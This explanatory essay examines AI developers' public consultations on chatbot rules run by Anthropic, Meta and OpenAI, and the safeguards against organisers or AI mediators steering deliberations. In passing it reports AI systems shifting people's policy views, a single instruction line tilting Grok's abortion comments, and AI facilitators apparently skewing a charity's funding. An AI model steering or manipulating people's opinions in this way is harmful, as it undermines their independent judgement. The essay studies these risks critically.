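In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!". The two organisations turned the answers into a constitution, a list of written principles, and trained a model on it. Anthropic describes the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), and Huang and colleagues (2024) give more detail in a paper of the same name.

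Meta has held Community Forums since 2022. Its October 2023 forum on chatbots was a deliberative poll run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and test processes for public input, without promising to follow the results. In 2025, OpenAI ran a consultation itself. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025).

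The latest forum on Meta's list, which the company updated in March 2026, took place in November 2025 and brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft also took part, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

| Step | Anthropic, 2023 | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Industry forum, 2025 |
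|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Meta chose the topic | OpenAI | Stanford with six companies |
| Participants | A survey firm recruited, and the organisers set the screening | Meta chose the countries and YouGov recruited | OpenAI | Samples from two countries |
| What people saw | Instructions and 21 example statements | Briefing vetted by an advisory committee | Prompts and answers that OpenAI selected | Briefing and expert panels |
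| Moderation | Collective Intelligence Project | Stanford's automated platform | No discussion | Stanford's automated platform |
| Interpretation | Both organisers | Stanford | OpenAI's staff and models | Stanford |
| Published | Votes, statements, code and judgement calls | Results, including the control group's | Rankings and reasons | Results |
| Decision on use | Anthropic | Meta | OpenAI | Each company |

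Only the two Stanford events were full deliberations. Anthropic's participants voted on one another's short statements through the Polis platform, and OpenAI's worked alone. Neither group questioned experts or discussed the issues together. The two companies that ran most of the process themselves therefore also gave participants the least chance to challenge its design.

### Choosing what people respond to

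Participants in the Anthropic exercise could write their own rules, but they first saw examples. Seven of the 21 examples came directly from principles Anthropic already used. Huang and colleagues think the examples are unlikely to have changed the result, because the list grew to 275 statements and only the earliest voters were likely to see mostly examples. But they added the examples because pilot participants without them were confused and made out-of-scope proposals, so the examples did affect what people wrote. Nobody tested whether they also affected which values people thought of.

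The screening also narrowed the sample to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the previous month and had recently read news about it. The researchers added the screen because some unscreened participants in the pilots had typed nonsense. They judged that it would not bias the sample much because 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than having talked about AI within the month, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than the public whose values they were supposed to represent.

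The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which statements to remove, using criteria set in advance. It cut 1,127 submissions to 275. Many of those removed were duplicates or gibberish, but it also took out a proposal to keep AI from people with a criminal record and the statement "The AI should report illegal activity", because a principle used in training could not give the chatbot that ability. These decisions were reasonable if the aim was to train a model, but they meant that people could say how the chatbot should answer and not who should use it.

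OpenAI's participants had less control over the answers they ranked. The company selected the prompts and generated all four answers for each, trying to cover a range of realistic opinions. Participants could explain their rankings and write their own criteria for a good answer, but a person who thought all four answers were wrong still had to rank one of them first.

At Meta's forum, Stanford directed the design and an advisory committee vetted the briefing, but the wording of some proposals is still open to question. One asked whether chatbots should use people's past conversations "to offer the best user experience", and another whether they should use emotional cues to "offer the greatest potential support". Both present a benefit as certain. Some versions also mention a drawback, such as the user not being informed, and participants saw arguments for and against every proposal. As in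 the Tanzanian poll, the wording can't explain why participants changed their views differently from the control group. But it could have raised support in both groups, and a company deciding what to build will look at the level of support.

The industry forum's guiding questions were "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?". As with the pensions briefing in Brussels, someone who doubted the premise, in this case that people should use agents, had no obvious place to say so. Participants were still cautious about using agents for risky medical and financial tasks, and they wanted to give final approval. Six companies are less likely than one to steer a process towards a particular product, but all six have reason to want people to use agents.

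### Turning answers into rules

After the public has voted, someone has to decide which statements to keep. Anthropic and its partner kept those with the highest "group-aware consensus". Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted, and the score is roughly the share of one group that agreed with a statement multiplied by the share of the other. A statement backed by 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other scores 0.72, while one backed by 60 percent of each scores only 0.36. A high score therefore requires broad agreement in both groups, not just a simple majority.

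Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The lowest score included was 0.723, which a statement with equal support in both groups would reach at about 85 percent. The median score was 0.70, or about 84 percent in each group. An evenly supported median statement would therefore have been included if its support had risen by less than two percentage points in each group, and because the number of places was fixed, it would have displaced another statement.

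Huang and colleagues did this because they thought training was more likely to work on a document of familiar length, and because they wanted to compare two models that differed only in their constitutions. They also say there was no "true" reference point for the threshold. The high threshold gives some protection against steering, because a bare majority produced by a slanted process would fall far short of it. But it also excludes contested statements, such as one putting the common good above individual rights and another putting personal liberty above collective welfare. On such questions, the models' behaviour depended on the rest of their training, which Anthropic had chosen and which was identical for both. Both gave answers closer to those of self-described liberals than to those of conservatives.

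Anthropic's choice of training prompts may have limited the effect of the public's principles. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a grader model picks whichever of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle. Anthropic used the same prompts for both constitutions and called this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles had nothing to do with those prompts.

OpenAI used a model for much of the interpretation. Its Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model, read the Spec and ranked the same four answers that each participant had ranked. People agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI concluded that the public largely agreed with the Spec. But OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, and it acknowledges that this probably influenced the rankings. A model trained this way will often agree with people whatever the Spec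 contains, so part of the 80 percent may come from the earlier training. Running the ranker again without the Spec, or with a few of its points reversed, would show how much.

OpenAI tried two methods of drafting changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the wording that brought the ranker into closer agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then judged whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants cared about how a chatbot responds to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

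The loop comes closest to existing at OpenAI. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. If the public's rankings change the Spec, the Spec shapes later models, and one of those models does the next ranking, OpenAI will be using its own product to judge how well its rules match public opinion. The company says the automated results can change depending on the base model, so it could check for this by repeating the analysis with another developer's model.

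### Freedom to ignore the result

None of these exercises was binding on the developer. When Anthropic published its results, Claude relied on the constitution that Anthropic employees had curated, and the public's version went into a smaller experimental model. Only about half of the concepts and values in the two documents overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities.

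Meta says that the forums "inform" its products and policies. For example, it says the forum on bullying in the metaverse played a direct role in the addition of an automatic muting tool to its virtual worlds. One of its published criteria for choosing topics is that a topic should affect a whole area of governance and "not just a single product". That rules out the kind of question Meta would find hardest to answer vaguely, such as whether to withdraw a particular chatbot.

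OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others. It also warned that it was less likely to change the Spec's highest-level rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others. Some refusals were reasonable because participants compared answers to one prompt at a time and may not have considered what would happen if millions of people got the answer they preferred. Someone might accept a persuasive political message in a single chat without wanting a tool for mass persuasion.

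A developer can reserve the right to reject a group's proposals in good faith. Macron rejected three of the French climate convention's proposals, and few people would want a company to adopt a dangerous rule because 1,000 survey respondents liked it. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company refused for safety or commercial reasons, because it weighs both in private.

### What nobody has shown

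The evidence in earlier sections shows that a developer could steer a deliberation. Partisan moderators won votes at Yale, conversations with leading models changed people's views on policy, and a single line in Grok's instructions tilted its comments on abortion. There is also some evidence of unintended steering. A facilitator with neutral instructions apparently cost one charity part of its funding.

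There is no documented case of an AI developer rigging a public consultation about its own model, and the published records include results that a company trying to do so is unlikely to have wanted. At Meta's 2023 forum, Chang and colleagues found that taking part made people in Brazil, Spain and the United States less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. In the US, ratings fell by 0.6 of a point more among participants than among controls. Across the forum's four countries, the belief that gained the most support was that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data.

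Other results from the same event were more welcome. The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 percent to a majority of 54.4 percent, and support also rose in the other three countries. These figures don't subtract any change in the control group, so the forum may not have caused the rise. The share of American participants who had tried a chatbot also went up, from 59.5 to 71.3 percent, and they may have liked what they found. Nothing here suggests deception, but a forum can improve people's view of a company's kind of product just by introducing them to it.

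The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. Staff rarely publish their reasons for dropping a prompt or a topic, and a company that disliked a result could decline to release it. It would also be hard to distinguish ordinary care from steering. All organisers adjust a process when a pilot goes badly, and Anthropic had good grounds to do so when people submitted gibberish. But organisers who keep adjusting until the answers look sensible to them may end up with answers that reflect their own views.

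### Legitimacy-washing and the replies to it

Critics can object to a developer running the deliberation without proving that it manipulated the result. One objection, sometimes called legitimacy-washing, is that a company can gain a democratic reputation by consulting the public while keeping every decision for itself. Another is corporate capture, in which companies come to control a public process that should hold them to account.

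The law professor Gilad Abiri makes a version of the first argument in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution for Claude. Abiri says that it neither mentions the 2023 experiment nor uses its lessons, and that the company therefore showed that public input works and then ignored the evidence. He praises the document's seriousness and openness, and says he does not think Anthropic is acting in bad faith. He objects that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects.

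The argument about accountability is stronger than the one about evidence. The 2023 experiment showed that a company can train a model on the public's principles without making it worse at language or mathematics, and the model showed less social bias on one test. Anthropic called that difference clear but small, and people who used the models found them equally helpful. Abiri treats 50 percent overlap as 50 percent divergence, but a principle about access for disabled people adds to Anthropic's list without contradicting it. A company can also adopt an idea without saying where it came from, so the missing reference doesn't prove that the experiment had no influence, though it leaves participants with no way to find out whether it had any.

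In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, raise a related worry about the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let inspect their systems. They argue that if the labs engage the evaluators and also define the risk thresholds, the verdicts will not reassure rival companies and governments. They want a citizens' assembly that is independent of both labs and governments. Their reasoning about evaluators also applies to a consultation in which the developer picks the partner and the question.

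One argument from developers and their partners is that nobody else could do the work. Anthropic reported that the team doubted it could have trained the models without working closely with the method's inventors. Recruiting representative samples in several countries is also expensive, and few public bodies have offered to pay for a deliberation on chatbot behaviour. Even plans to take the decision away from companies rely on their knowledge. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected citizens choose the constitutions that models must follow to qualify for federal contracts, but experts from government and industry would compile the citizens' training materials. These points justify giving developers a place in the process, but they don't explain why a developer should also pick the question or have the last word on what the answers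 mean.

Developers can also point to their outside partners, which did limit their control. Meta did not moderate its own forum or analyse the results, and Anthropic did not moderate its own list of statements. But the same few partners work on several of these projects. Stanford's lab worked on both Meta's forums and the industry forum, and the Collective Intelligence Project advised the industry forum, according to *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*, a notice from the Stanford lab. A partner that hopes for another project has some reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if it never acts on that reason. Stanford's researchers also have a professional interest in the success of a method one of them invented.

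Kris Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, defends them by arguing that companies that consult the public build better products and regain trust. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), he also concedes that many early efforts to consult the public on AI were treated as "nice to have" and kept apart from the real decisions. Earlier, while Meta was still preparing its 2023 results, he told Democracy Technologies that the commitment was "very real" but that the company was working out how to bring the public's input into its system. Because he supports the forums and used to work on them, his concession is probably stronger evidence than his praise.

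The best defence of developer-run deliberation is that these developers publish a great deal. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says that Meta released its results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Anthropic released its votes and code along with a list of its own subjective choices, and OpenAI released its participants' rankings. Outsiders could rerun Anthropic's selection with a lower threshold to see which principles would have entered the constitution, or check OpenAI's 80 percent figure with a different ranker. Few government assemblies publish as much. But outsiders can only use this data to check what organisers did with the answers they collected, not to learn how people would have answered questions they weren't asked or what they would have proposed after seeing different examples.

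## Which safeguards catch undue influence?

Outsiders who receive an organiser's data after the event can check the counting, but by then the question, briefing and drafts have already influenced the group. Some safeguards try to prevent undue influence earlier, for example by reviewing the briefing or training the moderators. Others can only detect it, for example by giving two random halves of a group different versions of the question. Prevention costs much less, but organisers can't know whether it has worked unless someone also tests for undue influence.

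### Who reviews the briefing in a deliberative poll?

In a deliberative poll, an advisory board does the balance review. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin says the board should represent different points of view on the issue and vet both the briefing and its policy proposals. The briefing should give the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. In comments on a conference about public deliberation, Fishkin describes a wider role, in which a committee of stakeholders also supervises the questionnaire, the agenda and the choice of experts. The committee can therefore influence how the organisers measure opinion as well as what participants read, but it doesn't control how moderators behave.

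The briefing committees for the polls that Texas electricity companies commissioned in the 1990s drew members from consumer and environmental groups, the oil industry, large industrial customers and the companies' shareholders. For every poll, the committee produced a briefing that all its members accepted as fair and balanced.

Fishkin's criteria don't cover what happens if the members can't agree. If everyone has to accept the text, each member has a veto. An environmental group can block a briefing that exaggerates the cost of wind power, but an oil company can also hold out until a true but unwelcome sentence is removed. Printing both versions of a disputed claim, with the names of the groups behind them, would avoid this and show participants where the experts disagree.

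### Opponents, guarantors and outside evaluators

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, the opposing campaigns argue in front of the citizens instead of agreeing on a text beforehand. A panel of about two dozen voters, chosen by lottery, spends several days on one ballot measure. They question both campaigns and independent experts, then write a one-page statement that goes into the official voters' pamphlet. If one campaign leaves out an awkward fact, the other has a strong incentive to raise it.

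This works best when the two sides already exist, as they do for a ballot measure. A question such as how to cut emissions has no obvious pair of opposing sides, so the organisers would have to choose them. Facts that embarrass both campaigns may also go unmentioned. Gastil and his colleagues found that voters who read the panels' statements learned about the measures, but that does not show the hearings were fair.

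The French climate convention had a governance committee to plan the sessions and three guarantors to watch over its independence. A guarantor can object publicly without approving every document. But one of the three, the filmmaker Cyril Dion, was a climate campaigner who had pressed President Macron to hold the convention. He may have done the job scrupulously, but a member who doubted the need for strict climate policy would have had little reason to see him as neutral.

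The OECD's 2020 principles for deliberative processes recommend that a team at arm's length from the public authority run the process and have the final say over procedure. They also recommend that members be able to ask for more information and speakers. The evaluation guidelines that followed in 2021 recommend independent evaluation, which can help the next organiser see what went wrong but comes too late for the group concerned. Both documents are voluntary.

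### Do balance reviews work?

No one appears to have tested whether reviewers notice slanted material. The Texas committees' agreement shows only that the briefings satisfied their members. After the Houston poll, the University of Texas at Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998) reported that already strong support for renewable energy and conservation had increased dramatically. People may have learned something important about renewable energy, or the material may have favoured it. The committee's approval makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

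Tomorrow's Europe, the 2007 poll in Brussels, shows that a briefing can still be slanted after politicians with opposing views have reviewed it. The reviewers ranged from the eurosceptic Jens-Peter Bonde to the pro-EU Andrew Duff. The online magazine openDemocracy found a good degree of balance in the briefing's outlines of the arguments, although it questioned whether the event was as impartial as the organisers claimed. Yet Barisione later pointed out that the pages on pensions presented an ageing population mainly as a financial problem. Bonde and Duff disagreed about how much power the EU should have, but people who disagree about that can share the same view of pensions. Reviewers chosen for their differences on one question may therefore have no reason to object to how a briefing frames another.

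Critics can therefore say that whoever picks the reviewers decides what counts as balance. Fishkin, a guest at that conference, made a similar complaint there, writing that "It matters greatly who is in the room." The conference brought together specialists in deliberation and in settling disputes. By one participant's count, the dispute specialists outnumbered the others 20 to six, and the critics present were all critics of deliberation. The organisers probably didn't mean to exclude anyone, and most people who appoint an advisory board wouldn't either.

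Organisers can weaken this objection by giving up some control over the choice of speakers and evidence. According to the RSA, a British charity, past UK assemblies have handed parts of this choice to an independent advisory group. The wider public can also nominate speakers or submit evidence. Organisers could also let each reviewer name one person who disagrees with her, which would bring in opponents the organisers hadn't thought of. These methods don't remove the problem, since somebody still chooses the first reviewers or picks from the nominations.

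Organisers could estimate how much a review misses. They could plant known flaws in a draft, such as a missing option or a cost given for only one policy, and count how many the reviewers find. They could also have two panels review the same booklet without conferring. Suppose the first panel marks 20 problems, the second marks 15, and ten are on both lists. The second panel found half of the problems on the first panel's list. If it also found half of all the problems, there are about 30 in total. The panels found 25 between them, so they probably missed about five. The true number would be higher if both panels tended to overlook the same problems, as they might with a frame that seems obvious to everyone.

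### Testing the question and letting members change it

Survey researchers test wording by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question. Assembly organisers could do the same with the remit, for example by asking half the tables how to make pensions affordable and the other half how to make them adequate. If the two halves reach different conclusions, the wording matters.

But the test works only if the tables stay apart. When Druckman and Nelson had readers of two different articles talk to each other, the framing effect disappeared. Mixing people who have seen different wordings may therefore protect them from a frame, but it prevents the organisers from measuring the frame's effect. The organisers could keep the tables apart for the first day, compare their answers, and then mix the members. A difference would show that at least one wording had an influence, but it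 wouldn't show which wording was fairer.

The RSA recommends testing the question first, and ideally drafting it with residents and politicians. It also advises against yes-or-no questions, which leave members little room for trade-offs. Residents can point out a question they find loaded or confusing, but they are no more likely than the organisers to notice a framing that most of the public shares.

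Members can also correct a remit themselves if the organisers let them amend it. The best time to ask them is probably midway through the process, when they know enough to see what is missing and can still use a wider question. A separate vote on the remit would make it easier to object, because a member who objects alone on the first morning may feel she is holding everyone up. The Irish members used a power to amend when they expanded the list of grounds for abortion. However, members can't restore an option that none of them has heard of, and no trial has compared groups with and without this power.

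### Moderators

Training is meant to limit a moderator's influence. Random assignment stops organisers from sending a sympathetic moderator to an undecided table and makes the moderator's influence measurable, but doesn't limit it. Deliberative polls use both. A synopsis from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore describes groups that are randomly assigned and moderators who are trained to intervene as little and as neutrally as possible.

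Fishkin also wants moderators to stop anyone from dominating the discussion, which can conflict with intervening as little as possible. A moderator who interrupts a talkative supporter of one policy may be protecting the quieter members or weakening the case for that policy. Training should cover when to intervene, and observers should check whether moderators interrupt both sides at similar rates.

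The gas poll in Tanzania is the best evidence that trained, passive moderators can leave opinions alone. It had no untrained moderators for comparison, so the training may not be the reason. Random assignment would also miss an influence that all the moderators shared, such as training that taught them to steer groups away from angry disagreements.

### Critiques, minority reports and secret ballots

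Members can object to a draft, and a minority report lets them keep objecting after they lose the vote. In the Habermas Machine trials, minority views carried more weight in the group statements after participants critiqued the drafts, but that doesn't show that the minority got anything it had asked for. A minority report protects better than critiques do against a text that plays down disagreement, because the dissenters write it themselves. It also gives readers a second account of the evidence.

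Both depend on members who know that they disagree and are willing to say so. Someone who has changed her mind because of a slanted briefing has nothing to report, and someone who gave way to the majority may not want to reopen the argument. Fishkin therefore prefers confidential questionnaires, before and after the event, to a jury-style verdict. Confidential answers reduce the pressure to go along with others, and comparing them with the group's statement can reveal that some members accepted a text they didn't believe. The questionnaires don't help when pressure has already changed members' opinions or when a question offers the wrong options.

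### Publishing the prompts and changing the model

Deliberative polls already publish some of their materials. Brookings' *Informed Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* describes briefings that anyone can read, so a group left off the advisory board can still point out a mistake. The equivalent for an AI facilitator or mediator is to publish its instructions, its exact model version and a log of what it received and wrote.

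Besides reading an AI system's instructions, outsiders have to rerun it with parts of them removed, which is how researchers caught the line that tilted Grok's comments on abortion. The instructions also don't show any lean that the model acquired in training. Enríquez and colleagues add that a manipulative system could be fully open about how it works and still undermine deliberation. Logs are more useful because outsiders can rerun them, but they may contain opinions that people shared only because no other member would see them. An exact rerun would also be impossible if the developer withdrew the model.

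Researchers can look for a lean that comes from a mediator's training by giving the same opinions to mediators from different developers. Tessler and colleagues say the questions and data from the Habermas Machine trials are public, and that a similar mediator could be built from ordinary chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude. For a first test, researchers could run each group's opinions through each mediator several times, because a model's wording varies. Readers who don't know which mediator wrote each statement would then judge how far it supports the proposal.

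This test needs little data because it compares two texts based on the same opinions. Suppose readers score the statements from 0 to 1, and the difference between two mediators' scores for the same group has a standard deviation of 0.2. Detecting an average difference of 0.05 would then require the opinions of about 125 groups, but no new participants.

No one seems to have published a comparison of the statements that different AI mediators write for the same group. If the statements disagreed, at least one mediator would be slanted, but the comparison wouldn't show which. If they agreed, the mediators may still share a slant, because developers train their models on much of the same text. The comparison also wouldn't show whether a slanted statement changes people's conclusions, which would have to be tested with people.

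### How many people would a test need?

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a mediator raises support for a proposal from about 50 percent to 55. She randomly assigns participants to two versions of the process that differ only in the mediator, and compares the final votes. By convention, she wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift of this size and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The number of people she needs for each version is

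*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *p* is the level of support and *d* is the shift. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detecting the shift. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05, the formula gives 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or 1,568 people for each version.

That figure holds only if votes are independent, but people in the same group influence one another. The usual correction multiplies the figure by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the group size and *r* is the intragroup correlation, a measure of how similar the members' final answers are. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, so each version needs about 2,195 people, or about 4,390 for both. If the correlation were 0.3, each version would need about 3,450.

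| Shift to detect, around 50 percent | People per version if independent | People per version in groups of five, correlation 0.1 | Groups per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,568 | 2,195 | 439 |
| 10 points | 392 | 549 | 110 |
| 20 points | 98 | 137 | 28 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people. A study of fewer than 300 people would detect the effect of a moderator as influential as the partisan ones at Yale, but not that of a subtle bias in drafting.

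Ordinary assemblies have far too few members for this comparison to reveal small shifts. If an organiser split 100 members into two halves, with groups of five and the same correlation, she could reliably detect only a shift of about 33 points or more. She would detect a five-point shift about 7 percent of the time, barely above the 5 percent false-alarm rate. Steering of that size would go unnoticed in almost any single assembly, although it could decide a close vote.

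Fishkin makes a related argument against citizens' juries of about 25 people, which he considers too small to distinguish a real change of opinion from chance. But a sample large enough to show that opinions changed may still be too small to show that the organisers' choices changed them. A poll of 500 people split between two briefings could reliably detect a difference of about 15 points or more under the same assumptions.

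Organisers can reduce the number of participants needed by adjusting for people's starting opinions. If answers before and after the event have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes about half of the unexplained variation and cuts the requirement from 2,195 people per version to roughly 1,120. Organisers could also pool results from several assemblies that randomly assign the same two mediators. Without the adjustment, this would take about 44 assemblies of 100 people, and the results can be pooled only if the suspected lean is in the same direction across assemblies, such as towards the status quo.

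### Satisfaction ratings can't do the job

A much easier check is to ask participants whether the process was fair, and organisers often cite such ratings. In a question-and-answer document that the Stanford Woods Institute published on a deliberative poll about climate change, someone asked how participants come to accept that the experts are neutral. The answer cited the balanced advisory groups and added that briefings and experts "uniformly get very high ratings" from participants.

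Participants' ratings can reveal steering only if they tend to be lower when steering occurs. If nine in ten people call a fair briefing balanced and nine in ten say the same about a slanted one, the organiser can't use the score to tell which she has. Uniformly high ratings could mean that all the briefings were good or that participants can't tell the difference. Participants know whether the moderator was rude and whether they had time to speak, but not what the briefing left out, what the other drafts said or how they would have voted with a different moderator.

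Worse tools may even get higher ratings. Enríquez and colleagues note that people may prefer validation to challenge and simple answers to complicated ones, so a tool that improves the discussion could be rated lower. In the charity study, participants preferred to have an AI facilitator even though the facilitators apparently reduced one charity's share.

The ratings become more informative if organisers separate them by participants' initial opinions. They could ask people who opposed a policy at the start whether the briefing made the best case against it, and compare their answers with supporters' answers. A large gap would be a reason to review the briefing, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because opponents won't notice if the briefing omits an argument they have never heard.

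### What 50 uses of AI show about safeguards

Governments are adopting AI for public participation faster than anyone is testing these checks. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), produced with and partly funded by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reviews 50 uses in 22 countries. It sorts the tools into nine types, including facilitation. The most common were sense-making (analysing large numbers of comments), virtual assistants and translation. Most uses were local, and 32 of the 50 were pilots or one-off projects, according to the report's third chapter, *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*.

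The review identifies several of the dangers that the experiments on drafting and facilitation raised. AI facilitators trained on partial data might silence minority views, and a model that drafts consensus statements might oversimplify a debate and propose "central options". Officials may also trust a model's output because they assume it is neutral. But the review surveys practice rather than testing it. Its second chapter, OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, says that the cases came from desk research and that the findings can't be generalised to other uses. The chapter also says that the Habermas Machine improved consensus-building in "a UK virtual assembly of 5,734 participants", but that number covers all the trials, and the virtual assembly had 200 members.

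The OECD's recommendations are least detailed on steering. It suggests audits and registers of automated systems, training for officials, ways for citizens to complain and low-tech alternatives for people who struggle with digital tools. For harm to the quality and depth of deliberation, its table of remedies has one line, "Choose carefully AI tools to enforce equality and fairness", with no explanation of how an official would identify such tools. The Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms since 2022, with guidance on how to object to a decision based on one. A similar entry for an AI mediator would let members see which system drafted their statement, but not which side it favoured.

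The OECD warns governments against depending on one supplier and recommends systems that work with those of other firms. Following this advice would also help with testing, because an organiser could swap in a second developer's model and compare the results, which may not be possible when tied to a single platform.

Several of the 50 uses could also strengthen older safeguards. At a Belgian citizens' panel on AI in 2023, facilitators recorded the discussions and transcribed them with an AI tool, which made the record more accurate and saved time. Transcripts of every table would let outsiders check how moderators divided speaking time and whether their summaries matched what people had said. In France, an official advisory body has used an AI tool that lets anyone search the records of the citizens' convention on the end of life, with references to the videos and documents. But a model used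 to find the important passages may skip some. When the British government tested Consult, a tool for analysing responses to consultations, it identified themes well but struggled to find missing ones.

### When the organiser has a stake

These safeguards are weaker if the organiser controls them and wants a particular answer. For example, an AI developer that consults the public about its own chatbot can pick the reviewers, choose which prompts to publish and decide whether to test a rival's model. Its stake in the result is a reason to give those decisions to someone else.

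Texas's electricity industry offers a precedent. In the 1990s, according to the University of Texas at Austin, companies needed the state Public Utility Commission's approval for new power sources and had to consult the public before applying. The commission required them to use scientific samples and to give participants a chance to learn about the issues through an interactive process before giving their views. Houston Lighting and Power commissioned its deliberative poll under these rules. The company had a financial interest in the answer, but the regulator set the standard for the consultation, and participants questioned competing experts and the commissioners.

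AI developers have run their consultations voluntarily, so they could decide whether and how to hold them. Under an arrangement like the one in Texas, an outside body would set the question and appoint the reviewers, while the developer paid for the event and supplied technical facts. If the event used an AI mediator, another developer's model would draft some of the statements. The outside body would publish the results whether or not the developer liked them. The developer's funding would still give it some influence over whether the same partner got further work, unless the money passed through a common fund. The Texas precedent is encouraging but not conclusive, because nobody compared those polls with similar ones that the companies had controlled alone.

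The table matches each lever to its main safeguards.

| Lever | Safeguard | Evidence for it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Two versions for random halves of the group | Survey practice, and experiments that show framing effects | A frame that both versions share |
| Remit and option list | Testing with residents, and members' power to amend | Irish members used the power, but no trial has compared groups with and without it | Options that no member has heard of |
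| Briefing and experts | Balance review, and publication of the materials | Texas committees agreed on every briefing, but no one has tested whether reviewers catch a slant | Frames and omissions that the reviewers share |
| Human moderator | Training, random assignment and transcripts | Moderators' opinions had no detectable effect in Tanzania | Habits that all the moderators share |
| AI facilitator | Published prompts and logs, and a second model at some tables | Removing one line of Grok's instructions exposed its effect | A lean that both models share |
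| AI mediator or human drafter | Critiques, minority reports, secret ballots and other developers' mediators | Minority weight rose after critiques, but no comparison between developers' mediators is known | Objections that members no longer hold, and tilts too small for the sample |
| Organiser's own interest, including an AI developer's | An outside body that controls the question, the review and the publication of results | Texas required informed public consultation, but no comparison with company-run polls exists | Influence through funding, and the organiser's freedom to ignore the result |
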